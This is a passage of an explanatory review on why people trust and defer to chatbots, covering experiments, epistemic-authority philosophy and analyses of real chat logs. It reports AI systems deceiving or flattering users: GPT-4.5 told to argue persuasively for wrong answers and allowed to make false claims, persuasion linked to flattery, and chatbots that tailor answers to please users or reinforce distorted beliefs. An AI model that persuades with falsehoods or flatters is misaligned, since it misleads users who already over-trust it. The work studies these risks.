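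Accuracy is a better guide to the chatbot's influence than the following rate of 79.8%. In the first experiment, participants solved 45.8% of the puzzles without a chatbot, 71.0% with one primed to be right, and 31.5% with one primed to be wrong. The wrong answers therefore lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, although participants consulted the chatbot on only 52.8% of those puzzles. If the chatbot had no effect when participants didn't consult it, every 100 consultations turned about 27 correct answers into wrong ones. This effect is large, but only about a third of what one would infer from the following rate.

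Access to the chatbot raised participants' average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half its answers were wrong. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after each puzzle, and they were about as confident when the chatbot was primed to be wrong as when it was primed to be right.

The evidence that people followed the chatbot to save effort is mixed. If they did, they should have followed it more when short of time, but in the second experiment a 30-second limit did not raise the rate at which they followed wrong answers. The pooled analysis, however, did find that people under time pressure were less likely to reject a wrong answer and solve the puzzle themselves. The third experiment fits the effort explanation better. A bonus of 20 cents per correct answer, a lottery entry and immediate feedback more than doubled the rate at which participants rejected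 wrong answers. But the experimenters introduced all three together, so the money may have made participants try harder, or the feedback may have taught them that this chatbot made mistakes.

Shaw and Nave use these results to support a broad theory that AI is a third system of thought, alongside intuition and deliberation. They consider AI as influential in today's decisions as the other two, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026). Seven puzzles with deliberately tempting wrong answers can't establish that. The researchers call for tests on everyday decisions and moral judgement, and for studies that follow people over time.

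*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who received AI advice were less willing to admit that they didn't know an answer, even when the advice was wrong and the experiment paid them for accuracy. The study offers three possible explanations: people trusted the AI, having an answer in front of them made it seem easier to commit to one, or the fluent text suppressed the doubt that normally makes people pause. It did not test these explanations against each other. The AI was also wrong almost every time by design, so the study doesn't show whether a mostly reliable AI would have the same effect.

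### Fluent answers

People often take clear writing as a sign that the writer is competent. This makes some sense with human writers, because a person who can explain a tax rule clearly has usually understood it. But a language model writes clearly about almost anything, including things it has got wrong, so its clarity is a much weaker sign of competence. Yarza Navarro-Schär cites a similar argument that users overestimate the competence of medical chatbots because their replies mimic human reasoning.

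In one study that Yazan and colleagues review, people found information more credible, and were worse at spotting errors in it, when it came in a conversation rather than in static text like a Wikipedia article. In another, several participants thought a chatbot was more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense".

Neither finding isolates the effect of fluency. A conversation differs from an encyclopaedia article in tone and length, and it invites the social response described above. People also have good reason to consider whether an answer makes sense, since nonsensical answers are usually wrong. Shaw and Nave partly blame fluent, confident replies for cognitive surrender, but they did not compare such replies with clumsy ones. A proper test would present the same claims in fluent and awkward prose with the same stated certainty, because confident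 wording has its own effects, which a later section examines.

### Success in other subjects

Good experiences with a chatbot on one task may lead people to trust it on others, which Lee and See call trust with low specificity. For example, someone who has seen a chatbot write a good letter may go on to trust it with medical questions. One of Yazan and colleagues' participants wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it". Regular users in their study trusted chatbots more, with a correlation of 0.33, but this may be because people who already trust chatbots use them more.

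Their record of which pages participants opened is more informative. Participants mostly followed fixed habits, and the question they faced made almost no difference, although the six questions covered finance, geography, law and biology. Of the participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for every question and 63 never opened any. Participants who trusted chatbots more checked less, and their trust helped them when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

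This looks like trust in chatbots in general, with little regard for the subject. But participants opened ordinary web pages somewhat more often when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, so they did not disregard the subject entirely. The researchers also made most of the questions difficult in the same way, with several sources that each supported a slightly wrong answer, so participants may have had little reason to treat them differently. The study did not test directly whether trust carries over between subjects, which would require participants to watch a chatbot succeed in one subject and then decide whether to believe it in another.

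People can reasonably infer something about a chatbot's ability at one task from its performance on another. A model that handles tax law well probably handles contract law better than a weak model does. People go wrong when they assume that the same tasks are hard for chatbots and humans. A person who can explain the history of a grant programme can usually find out when it closes, but a chatbot may have learned the history from thousands of documents without ever seeing this year's notice.

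### Availability and freedom from judgement

A chatbot is easier to reach than a doctor, and it won't look shocked. Some people may prefer not to tell any human about an embarrassing symptom, as Weizenbaum's secretary perhaps preferred not to be overheard. If they tell only a chatbot, it is the only adviser with the details, and they may find that its advice fits them better than any general information they could look up.

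This is a better explanation of why people ask a chatbot than of why they believe it. Still, asking a chatbot first may make people more likely to believe it. Yazan and colleagues think that the chatbot's answer became an anchor because participants saw it first, and that many accepted it once one other source agreed. This would explain why participants who opened more web pages were no more accurate. But the study had no comparison group that searched before seeing the chatbot's answer. The pages may also have been misleading, since the researchers chose questions on which sources conflicted.

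### When is it reasonable to defer?

Deferring to an authority is often sensible. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the classic account of why in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which concerns authority over action. Suppose two people take a dispute to an arbitrator. She weighs their reasons and reaches a decision, which then replaces those reasons. Raz calls this replacement pre-emption. Asking her would be pointless if each party then acted on their own view of the original dispute. Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons that apply to them by following it than by trying to follow those reasons directly. He adds that its directives should rest on those same reasons.

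In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski extended this account to belief. She argues that an authority's belief gives other people a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason replaces their own reasons instead of being added to them. In her view, a person is justified in deferring if they judge conscientiously, with an honest effort to get at the truth, that they are more likely to form a true belief by adopting the authority's view than by working the matter out themselves.

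One argument for letting an authority's judgment replace one's own reasons is that adding those reasons to the judgment would count the same evidence twice. If a dermatologist has examined a rash and identified it, the patient's own impression of it adds little, because the dermatologist has already taken its appearance into account. The other argument is that a person who can't tell when the better source is wrong loses accuracy by overriding it, as the 100-question example in the first section showed.

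One objection to pre-emption is that people need their own reasons as a safeguard. If a chatbot recommends ten times the dose printed on the packet, a user who has set aside everything else they know, as pre-emption requires, cannot notice the mistake. A defender of pre-emption can answer that the packet is evidence that the chatbot is no authority on this drug. But then the user is relying on their own reasons to decide when to defer to the chatbot.

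The alternative to pre-emption is to treat the chatbot's answer as strong evidence and weigh it with everything else. Suppose the chatbot is right on 80% of two-option questions, and its errors are independent of the user's. On a topic where the user is right 60% of the time, the chatbot alone is right on 32% of questions (0.8 × 0.4) and the user alone on 12% (0.2 × 0.6), so the chatbot is right in 73% of their disagreements. On a topic where the user is right 90% of the time, those figures are 8% and 18%, so the chatbot is right in only 31% of disagreements. Under these assumptions, the user should side with whichever is more accurate on that kind of question. Pre-emption leads to the same choice if the user judges the chatbot's authority topic by topic, but it goes wrong if they judge it by the chatbot's average accuracy.

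A chatbot meets some of the conditions for authority better than others. Zagzebski has in mind a person with beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model believes anything. If a chatbot changes its answer to please the user, as discussed in a later section, it is hard to say what its view is. This objection isn't decisive, since people rightly rely on railway timetables, which have no beliefs. But a timetable is reliable because a railway company compiled it and runs its trains by it.

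Raz's requirement that an authority's directives rest on the relevant reasons is harder to meet. A chatbot's reply that applications close on Friday rests on the right evidence if the chatbot has read the agency's notice, but not if it has merely produced a likely day of the week, even if Friday is correct. The user sees the same sentence in both cases. A link would help them tell the difference, but only if they opened it. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot had instructions to provide links, but these accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited.

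A chatbot often meets the condition of being more accurate than the user. An applicant who doesn't know a deadline, for example, is better off with even a fallible source. But it is hard for users to judge conscientiously whether the chatbot meets this condition. Patients have some reason to think a doctor knows more than they do, because an examining body has tested the doctor and a regulator can withdraw the licence. Chatbot users have the chatbot's general reputation and their own past conversations, and in many of those they never found out whether the answer was right.

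Even so, people can do well by deferring to a source they haven't vetted. Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender is not irrational in itself and may be the best policy where an AI is statistically superior. Their first experiment illustrates this, although they don't present it that way. Participants with access to a chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, averaged over those it was primed to get right and those it was primed to get wrong, compared with 46% for participants who worked alone. The chatbot was wrong half the time, but access to it still helped slightly because people working alone missed more than half the puzzles.

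What deference should be compared with depends on what checking would cost. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the true deadline is before Friday, and the applicant plans to apply on Friday itself. Trusting the chatbot then carries an expected loss of €2.50 on a grant of €50, and €2,500 on a grant of €50,000. A ten-minute call to the agency is hardly worth making in the first case, and in the second it would be foolish not to make it. (Applying today would be better still.)

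## Can users learn when a chatbot is wrong?

In four preregistered experiments, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*) tested whether people learn when to believe a chatbot they use repeatedly. Participants who found out afterwards whether each answer was right learned to rely less on a bad assistant within a few conversations. Those who didn't find out followed an assistant that was always wrong about as often as one that was always right.

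### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. In one question, a sourdough starter doubled in size every day, and participants had to say when it was half the size it reached on day 10. The answer is day 9, but day 5 is tempting. The researchers chose questions that people find hard, and participants in the first experiment got 49% right, about what they would have got by guessing.

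Each participant then discussed five of the questions in a chat window with an "adviser", for up to five minutes per question, and answered each one again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5. The researchers told it to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, and allowed it to make false claims. They warned participants that the adviser might be wrong, but did not tell them that it had been assigned an answer to defend.

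The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record. They covered two questions the participant had confidently answered correctly and two they had confidently got wrong. A helpful assistant argued for the correct answer every time, a mixed one half the time, and an unhelpful one never. All three agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, because the helpful assistant backed the participant's correct answers and the unhelpful one backed their mistakes. Participants therefore couldn't judge the assistant by how often it agreed with them.

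In the fifth conversation, which served as the test, the assistant, whatever its record, argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers counted how many people changed their answer to agree with it.

| Experiment | Told the correct answer after each conversation? | Test question | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | One they were unsure about | 95% | 80% | 61% |
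| 2 (128 students) | No | One they were unsure about | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | Yes | One they had right and were sure about | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | No | One they had right and were sure about | 38% | – | 48% |

### What feedback changed

In the first experiment, students who received feedback followed the helpful assistant far more than the unhelpful one. But 61% of them still sided with the unhelpful assistant on the fifth question, after seeing it get the previous four wrong. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, assuming that people who are certain never switch at random and people with no idea do so half the time. Many students relied on the unhelpful assistant even though they rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at only 2.5 out of 7.

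Earlier experience with chatbots may explain some of this. Suppose a student starts out trusting the assistant as if it had already given them ten answers, nine of them correct. After four errors in a row, the record is nine correct out of fourteen, so the student still expects the assistant to be right 64% of the time. On a question they can only guess at, switching to the assistant's answer would then seem better than guessing. A student with no such history should have concluded after the same four errors that the assistant was right less than half the time.

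In the second experiment, students got no feedback, and the assistant's record made no difference to how many followed it on the test question. This was so even though they rated the helpful assistant as wrong less often than the other two (3.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.0 for both the mixed and the unhelpful one).

The third experiment addressed two weaknesses of this comparison. The first two experiments took place at different times, so the students might have differed, and students had little reason to defend their answer to the test question. This time the researchers assigned feedback at random and tested each student on the correct answer they felt surest about, with an average confidence of 95%, so every switch was a mistake. With feedback, 21% of students gave up their correct answer to the unhelpful assistant. Without feedback, 48% gave it up to the unhelpful assistant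 and 38% to the helpful one, which was not a reliable difference.

Feedback also made students more vulnerable to the helpful assistant, which persuaded 67% of them to abandon their correct answer. Its four confirmed successes gave them good reason to listen to it, but no warning that its fifth answer was wrong. Feedback could improve these students' calibration, but the experiment gave them little chance to improve their discrimination, because each assistant was simply good or bad and its errors weren't tied to any particular kind of question.

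It is understandable that students without feedback deferred to the chatbot, since their own certainty was a poor guide on these questions. Of the initial answers that people in these experiments gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong. Deferring would have served the students well if the chatbot had usually been right. But the conversations made people much more certain without making them more accurate. In the first experiment, average confidence on the test question rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

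### Does trust only fall?

Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in language models starts high and is "lost rather than gained". They had expected people to start out wary and to trust the assistant once it had proved itself, but reliance was high from the first conversation. In the first experiment, where students received feedback, the share who gave way when the assistant disagreed with them fell from 77% to 54% over the first four conversations with the mixed assistant, and from 56% to 35% with the unhelpful one. Reliance stayed high in the second experiment, which gave no feedback.

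The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second half is too strong. In the third experiment, the helpful assistant persuaded 67% of students who could see that its earlier answers were right, compared with 38% of those who couldn't. Seeing that the assistant had been right apparently made people rely on it more, at least on questions where they already had a firm view.

The results of the fourth experiment were similarly mixed. It used GPT-5 and US adults recruited online, with an average age of 37, and all of them received feedback. In the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it across the helpful and mixed groups. In the last conversation, the helpful version persuaded 90%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But by design, three quarters of GPT-5's answers were correct in the first conversations and only half were in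 the last, and correct answers may be easier to defend. The researchers also compared the final result with first conversations in the mixed group alone, where GPT-5 was equally likely to be right or wrong. By that comparison, the share of people persuaded rose from 74% to 90%. They had not planned this comparison, and another way of making it gave a less certain result.

The fourth experiment also compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants assigned an answer to defend. Over all the conversations, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65%. On the test question, people agreed with GPT-5 90% of the time when it had a perfect record, compared with 55% for the mixed version. A perfect record made little difference for human advisers (51%, compared with 45%).

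This is consistent with the polls in which people trust doctors more than chatbots, because the human advisers had no expertise and wrote messages about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Even when they were defending the correct answer, 35% of their conversations contained a false statement, compared with about 5% of GPT-5's. One told their partner that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Their partners may reasonably have given them little credit for turning out to be right. Jones and colleagues suggest another possibility, that people think past behaviour predicts future behaviour better for machines than for humans.

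### Is the truth more persuasive?

Users would need feedback less if a chatbot's false arguments sounded worse than its true ones. The evidence that they do is mixed. In the first experiment, the assistant was if anything slightly more persuasive on the test question when it was wrong (82%) than when it was right (76%), and the second experiment found no difference either. In the fourth, human advisers were much more persuasive with true arguments (65%) than with false ones (33%). GPT-5 was also more persuasive with true arguments (78% compared with 63%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

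Across the pooled conversations in which an assistant's record could not distort the comparison, language models persuaded 81% of people when arguing for true answers and 71% when arguing for false ones. The gap widened with people's initial confidence, from about one percentage point at 50% confidence to about 17 at 90%. Someone who confidently knows the right answer can resist a false argument, but people gave only about a fifth of their initial answers with that much confidence, and they mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know.

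The gap arose partly because the models occasionally abandoned a false position, and not only because listeners spotted bad arguments. GPT-4.5 did so in 54% of the conversations in which it had to defend the wrong answer about the sourdough. Without the conversations in which the model gave in, the overall advantage fell just short of significance. But discussion does seem to matter. In the third experiment, some students saw only a one-line message naming the assistant's answer, with no explanation. When these students received no feedback, they were no more likely to accept a true hint than a false one.

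People who noticed errors also continued to follow the assistant. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, students without feedback gave way to the unhelpful assistant less often than to the helpful one (53% versus 83%), apparently because some of its claims seemed wrong to them. But on the fifth question, they followed it just as readily as the helpful one. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

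Across the four experiments, confidence in their own answer most consistently predicted whether people resisted persuasion. People who enjoy effortful thinking were also somewhat harder to persuade, but self-rated expertise in physics, logic or probability made no difference. Of the tactics the researchers coded, flattery was most clearly linked to success, though they did not vary it experimentally.

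### How far the results carry over

The finding that people need feedback comes from experiments with students at one American university and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The fourth experiment used a newer model and a broader sample, but it had no group without feedback. Nobody earned money for correct answers. All the conversations took place in one sitting, so the experiments can't show what people learn over months of use.

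The assistants were also unusual. A chatbot instructed to argue for falsehoods may be more persuasive than one that errs by accident, and few commercial chatbots are wrong every time. The result without feedback is more striking because an assistant that is always wrong should be the easiest kind to detect. However, the design removed one of the main clues people normally use, which is how often an adviser agrees with them.

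### When people learn without feedback

In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) found that people can sometimes identify a good adviser without learning the correct answers. In their first experiment, 46 participants repeatedly judged which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots. The researchers adjusted the task so that everyone was right about 70% of the time. Four computer-generated advisers took turns giving advice. Two were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. Participants rated the accurate advisers higher and moved further towards their advice. Half the participants heard a tone after each wrong answer, but this made no reliable difference.

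They could do this because an accurate adviser agrees more often with anyone who is right more often than not. With two options and independent errors, two people agree when both are right or both are wrong. If *a* is the participant's accuracy and *b* the adviser's, the rate of agreement is

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

A participant who is right 70% of the time will agree with the 80% adviser on 62% of trials (both right on 56%, both wrong on 6%) and with the 60% adviser on 54% (both right on 42%, both wrong on 12%). The difference is small, but participants had about 100 trials with each adviser in which to notice it. They could also give more weight to agreement on trials where they felt sure, which Pescetelli and Yeung call the agreement-in-confidence heuristic.

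By the same formula, this method fails when a person is right only half the time on two-option questions, because the rate of agreement is then 50% however good the adviser is. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments were close to this point even before the researchers fixed the number of disagreements. In general, people who know the least about a subject, and so have the most reason to ask a chatbot, learn the least about its reliability by comparing its answers with their own.

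Agreement is also a misleading sign of accuracy when the adviser shares the person's errors. In a second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung varied accuracy and agreement separately, so that some advisers agreed often but were frequently wrong. Participants without feedback rated the agreeable advisers as more competent and showed no sign of rating the accurate ones higher. Accuracy slightly affected how far they moved towards the advice, but agreement affected this more. With feedback, accuracy strongly affected the ratings, although agreement still raised them somewhat. A chatbot that repeats a popular misconception, or adjusts its answers to suit the user, could gain undeserved trust in the same way.

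People can also learn from the content of advice. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, studied how advisers gain and lose a reputation. In a task that Jones and colleagues describe, people estimated the dates of historical events after receiving an adviser's best guess with a range around it. A very wide range, or a guess of 1450 for the signing of the US Constitution, suggests that the adviser doesn't know. A guess of 1778 may jog the person's own memory and confirm that the adviser is competent. Advice on a choice between two options offers fewer such clues, and a chatbot can surround a poor answer with a plausible explanation. The grant applicant would know something was wrong if the chatbot said that applications close on 31 February, but they can't tell from the answer alone whether Friday is wrong.

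Yaniv and Kleinberger found that reputations form quickly and may be easier to lose than to gain, which fits the drop in reliance that Jones and colleagues saw. But an adviser can lose its reputation only if people find out about its errors. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) found that advisers who were confident and wrong got low credibility ratings when people could see their record. When information about accuracy was unavailable or costly to get, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate.

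### Why ordinary use teaches so little

Outside the laboratory, feedback often comes late or not at all. Advice about diet or savings may take years to prove right or wrong, and a user who asks what a friend meant by a remark may never find out. Even a clear outcome can be hard to interpret. If a chatbot helps with a grant application that fails, the advice may have been bad, or there may have been many better applicants. The outcomes people do see are also a biased sample. A user who applies on Wednesday after a chatbot gives Friday as the deadline will discover the error if the true deadline was Tuesday, but not if it was the following Monday.

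Users do notice some errors. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 68% of ChatGPT users said they had experienced hallucinations, most often recognising them by the poor quality of the answer. That clue doesn't help with plausible errors. When asked about the effect on their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight fall and 31% a significant loss. Some of those whose trust didn't change may have learned to expect errors already. Others may have overreacted. After seeing the survey's example, one person who apparently hadn't known that chatbots invent things wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure".

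A user who catches an error still has to work out what it implies for other questions. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how models commonly answer one question correctly and then make a confident mistake on another that looks much the same. A small change in wording can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The paper cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar. A chatbot's correct answer about one tax rule is therefore weaker evidence that it will be right about the next than an accountant's would be.

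For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of people seeing a model get something right or wrong and judging where else it would succeed. Software could predict how people generalised, but the models' performance did not always follow the same pattern. More capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them, especially when mistakes had serious consequences, because good answers elsewhere had made people expect too much. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the size of this mismatch may have changed. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that the underlying problem remains, because current systems lack some of the abilities behind human performance, and so people's intuitions about how a system's behaviour carries over from one task to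 another are badly wrong.

A more accurate chatbot also gives its users fewer errors to learn from. Someone who checks ten answers from a chatbot that is wrong 20% of the time has an 89% chance of finding at least one error. If it is wrong 2% of the time, the chance is 18%, and most people who check ten answers will conclude that it doesn't make mistakes. People are also worse at noticing rare problems. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a paper on language models, summarises evidence from research on human attention that people watching for a signal miss it more often as it becomes rarer and as they watch for longer.

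This is a reason to be cautious about individual answers, but not to prefer a worse chatbot. A user who catches half of the first chatbot's errors still accepts ten wrong answers in a hundred, while a user who catches none of the second's accepts two. The second chatbot's advantage could disappear if its better record leads people to ask about matters where a single error does far more damage.

Even a visible failure may not keep people alert for long. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people overseeing AI agents, which are programs that carry out whole tasks. Some of the tasks contained faults with no outward sign. When such a task came straight after an obvious failure, participants found and resolved the fault in 12 of 24 cases. When one correctly completed task came in between, they did so in 1 of 11. These numbers are small, and the paper presents the effect as suggestive. Participants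 who missed a hidden fault were often highly confident, and seeing the result of the previous round did not correct their overconfidence.

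## How often do users question chatbots in real conversations?

Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 chatbot answers from real conversations, each paired with the user's next message, and found that users questioned a little over a quarter of the answers that made a checkable claim. Such logs record what people type when no experimenter has set the question, but not what they believe or look up elsewhere.

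### Accepting, checking and challenging

The pairs come from two public collections. ShareChat contains conversations that people posted publicly, and Biswas and Lin used those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to have them recorded. The researchers used a language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to find the pairs in which the answer made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's message engaged with it. There were 368,644 of these, and the model gave each message one of three labels:

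- Accepting: the user carries on without visibly questioning the answer, whether or not they say they agree.
- Checking: the user asks for evidence, reasons or confirmation, without offering a competing answer.
- Challenging: the user says the answer is wrong or proposes a correction or alternative, whether or not the user is right.

If a chatbot says applications close on Friday, the reply "Where does it say that?" counts as checking, "The notice says Monday" as challenging, and "Which documents do I need?" as accepting. A message that both asks for a source and offers a correction counts as challenging.

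Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers (30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat). This figure is approximate, because a human reviewer agreed with about 90% of the checking and challenging labels but only 81% of the accepting ones. If users had in fact checked or challenged every answer wrongly labelled as accepted, the true rate would be about 40%. With only one reviewer, it is also unclear how often two people would agree on the labels.

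Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In conversations with at least five qualifying answers, the most sceptical tenth of users questioned more than 70% of what they read. Conversations with this much questioning were more common in technical help (14.0%) and requests for information (12.4%) than in writing tasks (5.2%). After a challenge, 35% of users' next messages were also challenges, compared with 10% after an acceptance. About three quarters of that difference remained when the researchers shuffled the order of messages within each conversation. The difference therefore arises mostly because some conversations contain more challenges than others, and only partly because one challenge leads to the next.

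The accepting label describes behaviour, so a user who carries on may still doubt the answer. If the applicant phones the agency, confirms that the deadline is Friday, and returns to ask about documents, their reply still counts as accepting even though they checked. If they phone and never return, the answer is not in the data because no message followed it. The analysis therefore leaves out the last answer in every conversation, which may often be the one the user acts on.

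Checking chatbot answers outside the conversation seems common. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) surveyed about 1,000 people, and 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, with looking online among the most common methods. Only 14 said they always did, and people may exaggerate how careful they are. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, which recorded the pages people opened, about a third of participants never opened an ordinary web page.

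### Authority without sources

Biswas and Lin also searched the answers for wording that invokes research, experts, reports or another outside authority. They found it in 31.9% of the answers, while only 1.33% contained a web address. Answers with such wording were hardly more likely than others to include an address.

The true gap between authority wording and web addresses is probably smaller. The search for authority wording used lists of phrases, and a reviewer judged only about two thirds of a small sample of matches to be correct. Adjusting for this lowers the 31.9% to about 21%, which is still 16 times the share with a web address. The logs also omit some sources that users could see. Perplexity, an AI search engine, keeps its sources in separate fields, and only 0.5% of its answers had a web address in the text. The ChatGPT and Gemini records have no comparable fields, so Perplexity's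 records allow a fairer test. Of Perplexity's answers with citation-like wording, 39.8% had neither a link nor a saved source, though users may have seen sources that the records did not preserve.

The researchers then compared what users did after answers with and without certain features, allowing for differences such as topic, length and model.

| Feature of the answer | Checking, relative to accepting | Challenging, relative to accepting |
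|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| Web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Suggestion to verify | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Appeal to authority | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Uncertain wording | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Confident wording | 0.96 | 1.08 |

A value of 1.83 means that the ratio of checks to acceptances was 83% higher when the answer included a refusal. The value of 0.96 for confident wording is too close to 1 to count as a difference. (The web address figures come from a version of the analysis with a coarser adjustment for the model.)

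These correlations don't show that links make people suspicious. A chatbot may include a link because the user has already asked for one, and a user who asks for sources is likely to keep asking questions. The features also predicted individual users' behavior poorly. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, they scored 0.551, compared with 0.592 for the user's topic, purpose and position in the conversation.

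Context also changed some of the associations. In technical help, users were slightly more likely to check an answer with uncertain wording (1.08) but less likely to challenge it (0.86). This makes sense, since a user told that a fault "may be" in the driver has more reason to ask a follow-up question and less to dispute.

### Do users question the wrong answers?

How often users question answers is weak evidence of how well they can tell wrong answers from right ones. If 10 of 100 answers are wrong, a user who questions 29 of the 100 could catch all 10 errors or none. Biswas and Lin did not assess whether the answers were correct.

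*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) mainly tests whether language models can imitate users, but it also examines 1,777 real WildChat conversations in which the chatbot clearly disagreed or agreed with a position the user had stated. A language model judged whether the chatbot was right. The table shows how often users pushed back on the chatbot's answer by doubting it, rejecting it or insisting on their own view.

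| | Chatbot judged right | Chatbot judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot disagreed with the user | 19.3% | 23.8% |
| Chatbot agreed with the user | 7.2% | 12.2% |

Users were about 12 percentage points more likely to push back when the chatbot disagreed with them, and about 5 points more likely when it was wrong. When the chatbot wrongly agreed with a user, only about one user in eight pushed back, roughly half the rate when it wrongly disagreed.

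The finding that error has a weaker effect is less certain, because it depends on a model's judgement of who was right. A second model judged about 150 of the disagreements, and by its judgements users pushed back against 26.6% of the wrong answers and 13.8% of the right ones. Users may therefore notice errors better than the main figures suggest, at least when the chatbot contradicts them.

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied 100,000 WildChat interactions and found that users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of the cases where something had gone wrong. These failures include false claims and straying off topic. In one type, which *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) lists as "the Confidence Trap", the chatbot states a wrong answer with unwarranted certainty and the user accepts it without challenge.

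The WildChat answers in this analysis date from around 2024, so Potts and Sudhof also replaced them with answers from three recent models. Failures became much rarer, but the vast majority were still invisible by their definition. Users never saw the new answers, so this comparison can't show how they would have reacted.

### Questioning Claude

For *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic measured how often people question its own chatbot, Claude. It used a Claude model to classify 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges. Users pointed out that Claude might be missing context in 20.3% of conversations, questioned its reasoning in 15.8%, and checked facts in 8.7%.

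All three behaviours were less common when Claude produced something such as a document or code. Users questioned its reasoning in 13.0% of those conversations, compared with 16.2% of the others, and checked facts in 5.5%, compared with 9.2%. A polished result may discourage questions, but people can also test code by running it, which the conversation wouldn't show.

These percentages are shares of conversations, while Biswas and Lin's 28.7% is a share of answers. If users questioned each answer independently at that rate, 82% of conversations with five answers would contain at least one question. The real share would be lower because questioning is concentrated in certain conversations, but probably still well above 15.8%. The two studies also count different things. For example, Biswas and Lin count any correction or proposed alternative as a challenge, even if the user never asks about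 the chatbot's reasoning.

### Treating Claude as an authority

At the other extreme, some people openly submit to a chatbot's judgement. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such cases in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 2025. They mainly studied "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's theory that the government is watching them, declare their partner "toxic", or write a message that the user sends unchanged to a former partner. They measured potential because a transcript rarely shows what happened afterwards.

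They also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: vulnerability, emotional attachment, dependence on the chatbot, and authority projection. Authority projection means treating the AI's guidance as superior or definitive. The researchers don't consider this harmful in itself, since people reasonably treat doctors as authorities. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

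| Authority projection | Example | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | "you're the expert on this" | 1 in 175 conversations |
| Moderate | "you know better than me" | 1 in 8,500 |
| Severe | "I submit to your wisdom completely" | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe cases were more common than moderate ones, which is odd and may be partly due to classification errors. Some of the flagged conversations involved role play, and in others the user had made Claude the servant, the reverse of what the researchers were looking for.

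These categories also miss most ordinary deference. An applicant who asks for a deadline, reads "Friday" and plans around it has deferred to the chatbot completely, but would count as using it as a tool. The rate of 1 in 3,900 estimates how often people declare their submission, and we can infer little from it about how often they take a chatbot's word for something.

Severe disempowerment potential was also rare, appearing in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. Users usually asked for the advice, with questions such as "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?", and rarely pushed back on the answer.

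In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018%, signs that the user had acted against their own values. Both figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, these signs were more common when users treated Claude as an authority.

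Sharma and colleagues also analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more positive ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs, often including regret, of having made value judgements or taken actions that were not really their own. Ratings stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because those users did not know the beliefs were false. High ratings therefore cannot replace ground-truth feedback. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether people were using Claude differently or different people were leaving ratings.

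A Claude model also did the classifying here, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones.

### What logs add to experiments

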